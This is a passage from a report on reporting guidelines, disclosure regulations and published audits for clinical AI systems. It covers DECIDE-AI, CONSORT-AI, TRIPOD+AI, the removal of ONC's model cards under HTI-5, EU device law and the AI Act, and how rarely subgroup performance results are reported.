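Once clinicians act on a system's output, its effect depends on them as well as on the software. DECIDE-AI therefore treats users as study participants, alongside patients. Authors should report how they recruited users, what experience and training the users had, and how often and why they disagreed with the system. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, also covers the condition and patients the system is for, its intended users and effect, and its planned place in patients' care.

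DECIDE-AI allows a team to change the software partway through an early study if the authors report the changes openly, though its developers debated whether to permit this. Such changes can make the results of a large trial impossible to interpret, but in an early study they can help the team fix problems before a trial begins. DECIDE-AI also makes a comparison group optional, because early studies are usually too small to show whether a system improves care.

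For randomized trials, SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the standard checklist for protocols, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the standard checklist for reports. Most of the items match, which makes it easier for readers to compare what a team planned with what it did. In the extra SPIRIT-AI item, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, ask authors to say whether earlier evidence came from a similar use, setting and population.

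Six items in each checklist cover the details of the system and its use. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of software that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. Researchers running such a trial should report the software version and whether it changed during the trial, because results for one version may not hold for the next, as the comparison of two versions of Transpara showed. They should explain how staff took, selected and processed the X-rays. They should also state which patients and images were eligible, since a system that works only on perfect images could otherwise look as robust as one that works on ordinary ones.

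Authors should also explain how the output led to a decision. Liu and colleagues use the example of a system that gives the probability that a skin lesion is cancer. The report should state the probability above which doctors remove the lesion and any cases in which they departed from the plan.

Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the results of any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did not do one. Liu and colleagues worried that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee or notice, and that a single fault could harm many patients if hospitals used the system widely. They encourage researchers to compare error rates between subgroups but do not require it, so a team can meet every item without analyzing its results by sex or ethnicity.

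### Guidelines for language models and datasets

Older checklists do not fully suit language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model's training data are also so vast that testers may not know whether their questions were included.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers studies in which researchers develop, adapt, prompt or test a language model. Fourteen of its 19 main items apply to every study. The other five depend on the study's design and task, so a team that only tests an existing model can skip items about building one.

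CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* summarizes what CHART asks researchers to report: the exact model, how they developed their prompts and entered them, the reference standard, a record of the answers, and any answers that could cause harm. The exact model matters because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, the researchers followed CHART and recorded how, when and where they questioned each of five chatbots.

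STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024 for people who create or use health datasets. Creators should document where the data came from, which groups are missing or poorly represented, how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and any biases they know of. People who use a dataset to build or test a system should identify the groups at risk of harm from that particular use and check performance in each. This goes further than a general request for subgroup results because it requires a reason for the choice of groups.

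FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline from 2025, covers the whole life of a system, from design to monitoring. The letters of "FUTURE" stand for its six principles. Fairness means that the system works equally well for different groups, and universality means that it works outside the place where its developers built it. Traceability requires documentation and continued monitoring. Usability means that the system suits the people who work with it, and robustness means that it copes with variation in real data. Explainability means that users can get meaningful information about the reasons for an output, which is close to the subject that DECIDE-AI left out. It is easier to include something that nobody has agreed how to measure in a set of design goals than in a checklist of facts to report.

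### How the checklists differ

The table compares the checklists for three stages: a test on patients' data, first use in care, and a randomized trial. The last column includes the relevant items from the standard trial checklists that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend.

| | TRIPOD+AI | DECIDE-AI | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and registration | Where to find both, or a statement that there is none | Reference to the protocol and registration number | Registry, registration number and access to the protocol |
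| Data provenance | Source, dates and representativeness of the data, and differences from the development data | Patients in the training data, and how staff obtained the input data | How staff acquired and selected the input data and handled poor or missing data |
| Subgroup results | Performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals | Differences in main outcomes between subgroups chosen in advance | Results of any subgroup analysis; comparison of error rates encouraged but not required |
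| Error analysis | No separate item | Errors and malfunctions, with their frequency, causes and possible effects on care | Results of any error analysis, or the reason for not doing one |
| Human use of the output | Intended users and place in patients' care | How users reached decisions, how often they disagreed with the system, and how easy it was to use | How the output contributed to decisions, and what expertise users needed |
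| Software version | No separate item; authors state how they calculated the predictions | Version, and any changes during the study | Version, and any changes during the trial |
| Code and data access | Availability of the study data and analysis code | Whether and how others can get the data and code | Whether and how others can get the system or its code |

TRIPOD+AI is the most demanding of these on subgroup results, but it has no separate items on errors or software versions. The trial checklists cover software versions and human use in detail but are weak on subgroups. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs all of this information, but a paper that follows only the checklist for its own stage may not provide it. Vasey and colleagues suggest that authors use DECIDE-AI together with a guideline for their study design.

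### A vague sentence rewritten

Suppose a paper on the knee software contains this sentence:

> The software detected osteoarthritis accurately in both men and women.

Item 23a of TRIPOD+AI asks authors to "report model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups." A version that complies might read:

> The software detected osteoarthritis in 354 of the 400 patients who had it (sensitivity 88.5%, 95% confidence interval 85% to 91%), including 148 of 160 men (92.5%, 87% to 96%) and 206 of 240 women (85.8%, 81% to 90%). Specificity was 90% in both men (243 of 270, 86% to 93%) and women (297 of 330, 86% to 93%).

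The new version shows that the software missed 14% of the women with osteoarthritis and 7.5% of the men. The gap in sensitivity is 6.7 percentage points (confidence interval about 1 to 13), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The original sentence contained none of this information, and a reader would probably have concluded that there was no gap.

The rewritten passage also goes beyond what the item demands. An AUROC and confidence interval for each sex would have met the requirement without showing how many women the software missed. The item does not require the patient counts that other researchers need to pool results. The word "key" also lets researchers choose the subgroups, so they could have reported results by sex and left out ethnicity. Readers would still need the threshold and the software version to interpret the figures or repeat the test.

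### Too many checklists

Kolbinger and colleagues counted 26 guidelines for medical AI published between 2009 and 2023, 21 of them in 2020 or later. Twelve each applied to a single field, such as dermatology or dental research. Together, the guidelines contained only 37 different items, so they overlapped a great deal. Kolbinger and colleagues argue that researchers struggle to decide which guideline to follow, and found that many leading journals do not require any.

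The number has since grown. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) found 27 reporting guidelines from 2020 to 2025, only eight of which are also on Kolbinger's list. TRIPOD appears on both, but in different versions. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability* (2026) counted 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI. Researchers who study language models can now choose among TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and several others, including *REporting checklist for FoundatIon and large laNguagE models (REFINE)* (2026).

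Guideline writers have tried to limit overlap. Collins and colleagues combined the rules for machine learning and older statistical methods in one checklist, and they tell authors to stop using the 2015 version. Vasey and colleagues wrote a guideline for a stage of testing that had none. Kolbinger and colleagues propose organizing guidelines by type of data instead of medical specialty, and updating existing ones instead of writing new ones. They also question whether AI checklists should repeat general requirements such as ethics approval. Separate checklists for early studies and large trials make sense because those studies answer different questions. Separate checklists for specialties that use the same kinds of images and software are harder to justify.

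### Uneven methods and limited evidence

The guidelines also vary in how carefully people developed them. Kolbinger and colleagues found that nine of the 26 came from a fully described formal consensus process. Six appeared to have used such a process but gave few details, and the other 11 had no formal process, did not involve the relevant groups, or did not clearly describe their method. Guidelines for a single specialty tended to use weaker methods.

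Vinay and colleagues scored the 27 guidelines with AGREE II, a tool with 23 questions in six areas. For rigor of development, DECIDE-AI scored 100%, STARD-AI 99%, TRIPOD-LLM 98% and CHART 89%. CLAIM scored 29%, and MINIMAR, another general checklist, scored 18%. The CLAIM score is for the original 2020 version, and the 2024 revision was developed using a Delphi survey.

These scores call for some caution because AGREE II is a tool for judging treatment guidelines. Vinay and colleagues fault TRIPOD+AI for not presenting options for managing the patient's condition, which a checklist for research papers has no reason to do. The scores are useful for seeing which groups documented their methods well, but much less useful for judging which checklist leads to better papers.

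More fundamentally, even a well-run Delphi process measures expert opinion, not benefit to patients. The experts may also have had little experience to draw on. Liu and colleagues searched a US trial registry in 2019 and found 316 trials of AI, only seven of which had published results. The choice of experts can also affect the outcome, and participants in the DECIDE-AI process came disproportionately from Europe, especially the United Kingdom.

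Liu and colleagues reply that they deliberately acted early to address poor reporting as soon as possible in a fast-moving field. They left out systems that keep learning while in use because there were no concrete examples in health care at the time, and they promised to return to the subject. Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that earlier guidelines, such as CONSORT, improved the reporting of studies, and they say that researchers will have to assess the effect of DECIDE-AI once people have used it. This is a reasonable defense of guidelines as a way to get fuller papers, but it does not show that patients do better as a result. Patients will benefit only if authors follow the checklist and hospitals and regulators make better decisions because of what they read.

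Some experts in the DECIDE-AI process objected that the list was too long for a single paper. Vasey and colleagues answer that authors can put details in supplements or refer to an earlier publication. Authors also don't need to have studied everything on the list. For example, if they did not examine how users' performance changed with experience, they can say so and explain why. This makes the checklist more practical, but it also lets a paper address every item and still leave important questions about the system unanswered.

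*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* reports that only about 11% of the frameworks it reviewed called for testing on independent data with attention to study design, and only 24% explicitly addressed human oversight. The testing figure is partly unfair to reporting guidelines, which are meant to make authors describe a test rather than to prescribe one. But it does show that authors can follow a guideline without running a strong test.

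### Complete reports of bad studies

Judging the strength of a test requires a different tool from a reporting checklist. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes the TRIPOD+AI team's plan to develop both. The tool for judging studies, PROBAST+AI, appeared in 2025. Reviewers use it to judge a study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its methods distorted the results, and its applicability, which is how well the study matches the patients and purpose they have in mind. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* lists the four areas that PROBAST+AI covers: participants, predictors (the information the model uses), outcomes and analysis.

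A team that tests a model on the same patients whose data it used for training can meet the relevant items in TRIPOD+AI by saying so clearly. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI should still rate the risk of bias as high, because a model usually performs better on patients whose data it was trained on. Another team might run an excellent test but not report which patients it excluded. The reviewer would then have to rate the risk as unclear, which can make a good study unusable.

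People often confuse reporting guidelines with tools for assessing risk of bias. Vinay and colleagues include PROBAST+AI, a risk-of-bias tool, in their list of reporting guidelines. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* criticizes CLAIM, a reporting guideline, for lacking a risk-of-bias score. A score that only counted the items reported could be misleading, because a team that tested its model on the training patients would still score well if it reported its methods fully.

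QUADAS is a family of tools for assessing bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that reviewers using the latest version, QUADAS-3, judge individual estimates instead of the study as a whole. This matters for subgroup results because one paper can contain both sound and unreliable figures. If nearly all the men in a study had a biopsy but many of the women had only a follow-up call, the sensitivity estimate could be reliable for men but not for women.

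## What the law requires developers to disclose

Reporting guidelines help readers only when somebody writes a paper, and a company can sell a medical AI system without publishing one. The law then determines what the company must disclose. In the United States, image readers such as Transpara are medical devices that the FDA reviews. Many of the risk scores in patient records are not, and another agency has set the disclosure rules for those. The European Union regulates both kinds mainly as medical devices. In both places, companies give regulators and customers far more information than they give the public.

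### Devices that the FDA reviews

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product doesn't have to use AI. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can qualify if it has the same intended use as the older product and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

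A company that applies this way must supply either a summary, which the FDA publishes, or a statement promising to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The summary has to describe the device, its intended use and any tests the company relied on to show equivalence. The general regulation does not list subgroup results among the required contents.

The FDA sets stricter conditions for some kinds of device. Its regulation for software that detects and helps diagnose abnormalities on radiology images requires a test set with enough cases from important subsets of patients and images to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. The labeling (the information supplied with the product) must summarize the results by factors such as stage of disease and imaging equipment. This breakdown would reveal many of the gaps caused by case mix. But the regulation's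 examples do not include sex or ethnicity, and the labeling is for users, so a company does not have to publish it.

The 2025 draft guidance, which covers AI devices in general, goes further. The FDA recommends that a company's application describe where the training and test data came from, how staff collected and processed them, and how experts established the reference standard. The application should also show that the test data are independent of the training data and represent the device's intended patients. A company that trained its software on images from one hospital and tested it on other images from there would have to explain why the result should hold elsewhere.

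The FDA recommends reporting the test's results with confidence intervals, overall and for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease. The aim is to find out whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The guidance also covers how easily people can use the device and how the company will monitor its performance after sale.

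Much of this evidence would stay in the confidential application, so the draft has a separate chapter on the public summary. It suggests that companies state that the device uses AI, explain how it does so, name the type of model, describe the development and test data, and say how they will update the model. The FDA also provides an example model card and a sample 510(k) summary that includes one. The FDA publishes these summaries, so a company that followed the sample would make its card public. Hospitals could then compare competing products before contacting vendors.

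None of this is compulsory. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is "suggested or recommended, but not required," and a company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law. The agency issued the draft on January 7, 2025, and had not finalized it when it drew up its plan for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. That plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, puts the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency means to publish if it has the resources. Finalizing the guidance would make it the agency's official view, which companies have good reason to follow, but would not oblige anyone to publish a model card.

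### Predictive tools in patient records

US law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that it does not analyze medical images and that clinicians can independently check the basis of its advice. Developers of predictive tools in patient records often rely on this exclusion. Until now, the main federal disclosure rules for these tools have come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

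ONC runs a certification program for electronic patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals must use certified software to participate in some Medicare programs. In a 2021 survey, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified system, so a condition of certification reaches almost every American hospital. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, cites these figures in its proposal to cut the program.

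Since 2012, certified systems have had to show the source of their decision support, such as a citation for the medical guideline behind a reminder. But a citation reveals little about a model trained on patient records. ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) therefore added requirements for predictive tools. Developers had until December 31, 2024, to comply, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. They had to describe each tool in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

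The regulation lists 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, in nine groups. Together they make up what most people call a model card.

| Group | Number of attributes | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who paid for its development |
| Purpose | 4 | Whether it is for all adults or only those on the wards |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Known risks, such as unreliable scores before a blood test |
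| Development data | 4 | Whether the model uses race or age as an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested it, and on which patients |
| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on outside data |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks that it still works |
| Updates | 2 | How the developer corrects poor performance |

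This list covers much of what a hospital needs to know, including several subjects that reporting guidelines address only briefly. For instance, TRIPOD+AI has no separate item on software versions, whereas developers had to explain in these cards how they update their tools. The cards also covered monitoring, which most papers cannot describe because they are finished before a hospital starts to use the system.

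ONC still left developers free to choose their measures of validity and fairness. Because measures of fairness conflict when a disease is more common in one group than another, a developer could choose the one on which its tool looked best. If nobody had validated the tool externally, the developer could satisfy the rule by marking that information as unavailable. This would alert a hospital to the missing validation, but the rule did not require anyone to carry it out.

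The rule also applied only to predictive tools that the record's developer supplied with its software. If a hospital bought a sepsis model from another company and connected it to the record on its own, neither that company nor the record's developer had to fill in a card. Developers had to publish a summary of how they managed the risks of their predictive tools, but they had to show the attributes on the card only to users of the software, so patients and outside researchers had no right to see them.

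### Why the government is removing the model cards

ONC proposed abolishing the cards in December 2025 and adopted a final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. From that date, certified software no longer has to show the source attributes. ONC also dropped the requirements that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the cards up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

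The removal of the model cards is part of a much larger cut to the program's certification criteria. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026). The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The criterion containing the model cards is among those revised. ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association opposed both that proposal and the complete removal of the cards. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements but still removed the cards.

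ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, presents the cuts as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. ONC expects that developers will have more time for the needs of doctors and hospitals, and that lower barriers to entry will give buyers more choice. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about health care AI, summarizes ONC's reasons for removing the cards in particular: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

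According to Healthcare Dive, ONC also argued in the proposal that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to remove bad algorithms or test tools on their own patients.

Most commenters opposed the plan to remove the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had focused on doctors, who have no time to study training data during a shift, instead of the hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams that can study it before anyone turns the tool on. They said these teams could also keep the card and later compare the developer's claims with the tool's performance. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement.

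The objection about readers is convincing. Developers' duty to give access under HTI-1 covered only a limited set of identified users, so a hospital could have reserved the cards for its safety committee and still used them as intended. How often clinicians opened them is therefore a poor measure of the cards' usefulness, and a better one would be how often a card led a hospital to reject a tool, restrict its use or test it locally.

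Neither side has published much evidence of that kind. ONC proposed ending the requirement less than a year after it took effect, and the cards were not public, so outside researchers could not easily study their effects. At that stage, one would expect a lack of evidence that the cards had helped patients, even if they had. Supporters can explain how a committee would use the cards, but they would also need hospital records to show that committees used them.

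The cost argument is also hard to assess. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic breaks down as about $108 million a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7%. But this estimate covers the whole rule, including many requirements unrelated to AI, so the cost of the cards can't be determined from it.

Removing the requirement will also shift some costs to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and request them again with every update. A large hospital group may manage this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask. Under HTI-1, for example, a single card could serve all the hundreds of hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model, but under HTI-5 each hospital may have to negotiate for the same facts. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*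 (2026), an opinion article published before the rule was final, argues that the developer should bear the cost because it controls the model. It describes the cards as the country's only mandatory transparency minimum for clinical AI.

Some developers may keep their model cards voluntarily. When ONC proposed dropping a requirement for software to list patients' implants, it argued that developers were unlikely to remove a feature they had already built and customers wanted. The same could be true of the screens that display the cards. But a card is useful only while it describes the current version of the tool, and developers will no longer have to keep it up to date.

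ONC's weakest argument is that other bodies are responsible. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's review. For those tools, that leaves the nondiscrimination rule, which has a different purpose and applies to different organizations.

### The rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools." The term covers anything used to support clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart.

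The rule binds hospitals, clinics and doctors who receive HHS funds, as well as many insurers and HHS itself. Since May 1, 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. A hospital could reduce that risk by testing the tool on its own patients, changing how staff use it or replacing it.

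The rule does not bind a company that only sells software to hospitals and receives no federal health funds. Such a company does not have to tell its customers which inputs its model uses, and hospitals do not have to publish what they find. The model cards helped fill this gap because one of the 31 attributes was whether a tool used characteristics such as race, sex or age. After December 28, hospitals will still have to look for these inputs, but federal law will no longer require developers of certified software to disclose them.

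Checking only a tool's inputs also misses many tools that perform unequally across patient groups. A program that reads chest X-rays may receive only the image and still detect disease less reliably in women than in men. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the specific duty to identify risky tools would not cover this program. The hospital would need subgroup results to discover the problem, and the rule does not require anyone to produce them.

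The part of the 2024 nondiscrimination rule that covers decision support tools remains in force. In October 2025, a federal judge voided the parts that prohibited discrimination based on gender identity, according to the law firm McDermott's *Healthcare Regulatory Check-Up Newsletter* (2025). That decision did not concern decision support, and a year later ONC was still relying on the rule to justify removing the model cards.

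### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The maker must evaluate the clinical evidence for the product and keep a technical file on its design and testing. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body (an independent organization approved by a national authority) checks the evidence before the product goes on sale.

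The instructions supplied to users must state the product's purpose, intended patients and users, performance and remaining risks. The regulation does not specify which performance measures to give and has no general requirement to report them by sex, age or ethnicity. A manufacturer could therefore report only overall sensitivity, unless the notified body asked for a breakdown.

The public sees much less than the authorities do. Manufacturers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in class III, the highest risk class. Software belongs in class III if a wrong decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm, but most AI products for reading images are in the two classes below it. Only the company, the notified body and the authorities see the technical files and clinical evaluations for those products. Since May 28, 2026,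 companies have had to use the main parts of Eudamed, a European database where the public can look up devices and certificates. This makes it easier to check whether a product has a certificate, but not to find out how well it performed in tests.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, would add more detailed requirements. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if a notified body has to check the device. Developers would have to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They would also have to look for biases in the data that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination.

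The instructions for use would have to state the system's accuracy, the measures used to calculate it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They would also have to give the system's performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate." This is the closest EU law comes to requiring subgroup results, but the Act does not define when they are appropriate, so a developer might leave out a group by arguing that it was too small to give a reliable figure.

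The Act is more specific about human oversight. Developers would have to design their systems so that the people in charge can understand the limits of the output, overrule it and stop the system. They would also need to be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment would have been better. Hospitals would have to assign oversight to staff with suitable training and authority. The instructions would need to describe the oversight measures, but the Act does not require a developer to publish a study showing that clinicians catch the system's errors.

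These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027, as their start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2, 2028, at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. A month later, as part of a revision of the device rules, it proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, although the Commission could add similar ones through device law. Manufacturers selling AI devices in Europe in December 2026 must therefore follow the Medical Device Regulation but not yet the AI Act's rules on data, accuracy and oversight.

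Even when those rules apply, most of the new information will go to customers and authorities. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but it does not require developers to register AI whose high-risk status comes from being part of a medical device.

### Australia's rule on software versions

Australia has a narrower requirement that addresses a common weakness in validation reports: manufacturers of medical software must show users the current version and build numbers. Radiologists can then check whether a published study tested the version they use, which matters for products such as Transpara whose results have changed between versions. The rule does not guarantee that such a study exists, but it costs manufacturers very little to follow.

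### Who must disclose what

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must disclose | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for 510(k) devices | Device makers | Evidence of equivalence, with a summary or a promise to supply information | FDA | The summary, or information on request; not the full application |
| FDA rule for software that detects and helps diagnose abnormalities on radiology images | Makers of that software | Test results broken down by factors such as disease stage and equipment | Users, through the labeling | Not necessarily |
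| FDA guidance of January 2025 | Nobody | Recommended: data, subgroup results, public summary; model card as an option | FDA and readers of the summary | Only what the company puts in the summary |
| HTI-1, until December 28, 2026 | Developers of certified patient records | 31 attributes of each predictive tool they supply; a summary of risk management | Users of the software | The risk summary only |
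| HTI-5, from December 28, 2026 | Developers of certified patient records | No model card for predictive tools | Nobody | No |
| Section 1557 rule | Health providers and insurers with federal funds, and HHS | Nothing routinely; they must look for and reduce risks of discrimination | Nobody routinely | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Technical file and clinical evaluation; instructions for use | Notified body and authorities; users | A performance summary for implants and class III devices only |
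| EU AI Act, not yet in force for devices | Makers of high-risk AI devices | Accuracy, limits, oversight measures and, "when appropriate," results for groups | Users and authorities | Not necessarily |
| Australian device rules | Makers of medical software | Current version and build numbers | Users | Not necessarily |

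## Audits of journal papers and FDA summaries

Guidelines and laws set out what a report should contain, and researchers audit reports to find out what is actually in them. They collect documents of one kind, list the items to look for and record which documents include each item. The resulting percentages depend on how strictly the auditors define an item and which documents they count in the total, and some widely quoted figures look quite different once those choices are clear.

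### Papers on products already on sale

As part of a large audit of journal papers, Walston and colleagues calculated the lowest sensitivity that an overall score allows. They searched PubMed and the Health AI Register, a database of products certified for sale in Europe, for studies that tested commercial radiology software on outside patients. They found 545 studies of 252 products. More than half of the products (135) had only one study each.

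Of the 545 studies, 392 (72%) gave the number of patients in at least two groups defined by sex, age, or race or ethnicity, but only 77 (14%) also reported how well the software performed in such groups. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, so a hospital choosing among the other 200 would find almost no published subgroup results.

| Characteristic | Relevant studies | Gave patient numbers | Gave numbers and results |
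|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age bands | 545 | 79 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 (8%) | 8 (1%) |

The first row leaves out 92 studies of conditions such as prostate disease, for which comparing men and women makes no sense. The second row leaves out 27 studies that gave results by age but not the number of patients in each age band. Without those numbers, readers cannot calculate confidence intervals or pool the results with those of other studies.

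The 315 studies that gave the numbers of men and women tested, but not the results for each sex, are the most frustrating. Most of the researchers could presumably have calculated the software's sensitivity for both groups, and even imprecise figures would have helped anyone pooling the studies.

Subgroup results were most common in studies of chest and bone X-rays, at 30% each. They appeared in 16% of mammography studies, 8% of MRI studies and 7% of ultrasound studies.

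Walston and colleagues found no significant change over time in how often studies included subgroup results. The odds that a study included them rose by an estimated 4% with each publication year (95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise). This interval is too wide to support their conclusion that such reporting has not become more common, because over ten years it compounds to a range from a fall of about a third to more than a threefold rise. The odds that a study described its patients did rise significantly, by about 6.5% a year.

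Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference either. The odds ratio was 1.01, but the interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the odds that a sponsored study included subgroup results could be anywhere from about half to almost twice those of other studies. In 269 of the 545 studies, authors had a direct relationship with the manufacturer, such as employment or shares. Those studies included subgroup results somewhat less often, but that difference could also be due to chance.

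One team member did the searching and data entry, so some studies may be missing or misclassified. A few such errors would not change the main result, because 14% is far from complete reporting.

Walston and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Authors tend to leave out details that are irrelevant to their hypothesis, and some patients decline to state their ethnicity. Leading journals prefer novel work to another test of a product that hundreds of hospitals already use, so these studies often end up in journals that charge authors to publish. When a hospital's records lack demographic details, Walston and colleagues recommend also running the software on a public benchmark dataset that includes them. This could reveal a weakness in the software but would not show how it performs on that hospital's patients.

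### Papers in other fields

The pattern is similar outside radiology. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers papers published from 2020 to 2023 in highly cited eye journals. About 59% of the papers reported patients' sex or gender, and 36% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. More than 80% did not discuss the limits of their reporting on race and ethnicity.

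Compliance with whole checklists is also partial. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in heart arteries, cites an average compliance of 63% with CLAIM, the checklist for imaging studies. Such an average counts easy and difficult items equally, so a paper could reach 63% without reporting any subgroup results.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) scored 87 publications about fairness on ten items drawn from guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together. The average score was 4.6 out of 10. Only seven publications described any monitoring of fairness after a system went into use.

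That average is hard to interpret because the 87 publications include reviews and tutorials, which had no model of their own to describe and could earn few points on some items. On the other hand, Alluhaibi had already excluded 92 papers for giving no results by patient group, so the average covers only publications that met this most basic requirement.

Five of the original studies defined their measure of disparity explicitly enough for Alluhaibi to compare the definitions, but no two definitions matched, so he could not pool the results. For example, one study might measure the gap in sensitivity between two groups, and another the gap between the best and worst of several groups. Publishing the counts behind each measure would avoid this problem.

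### FDA summaries side by side

Several teams have audited the public summaries of AI devices on the FDA's list. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 devices authorized in 2024 and compared their results with an earlier review of 692 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, nearly the same list as that earlier review. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the summaries of 903 devices. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, screened 1,105 summaries for evidence on the six FUTURE-AI principles.

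| Devices audited | What the auditors looked for | Published figure | Share of all devices audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 692, from 1995 to 2023 | Race or ethnicity of the patients | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 691, from 1995 to 2023 | Any assessment of bias between groups | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 903, up to August 2024 | Information on sex subgroups | 28.7% of devices with a clinical study | 16% |
| 168, from 2024 | Race or ethnicity of the patients | 15.5% | 15.5% |
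| 1,105, from 2021 to 2025 | Evidence on fairness | 25% of 519 summaries | 12% |

Another audit checked 1,012 summaries from 1970 to 2024 for 17 transparency items about the model's development and performance. On average, a summary contained 3.3 of them.

The 28.7% in the table looks much better than the other figures, mainly because its denominator includes only devices whose summaries reported a clinical performance study. Windecker and colleagues found such a study in the summaries of 505 of the 903 devices. In the rest, 218 summaries stated that there had been no such study, and 180 did not mention one. The 145 devices with information on sex are 28.7% of the 505 but 16% of the 903.

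Even 16% may overstate how often readers can see separate results for men and women, because Windecker and colleagues looked for "information on sex subgroups," which could include a summary that gave only the number of men and women in the test. The audit of 691 devices used a narrower measure and found assessments of bias by sex for 49 of them (7%).

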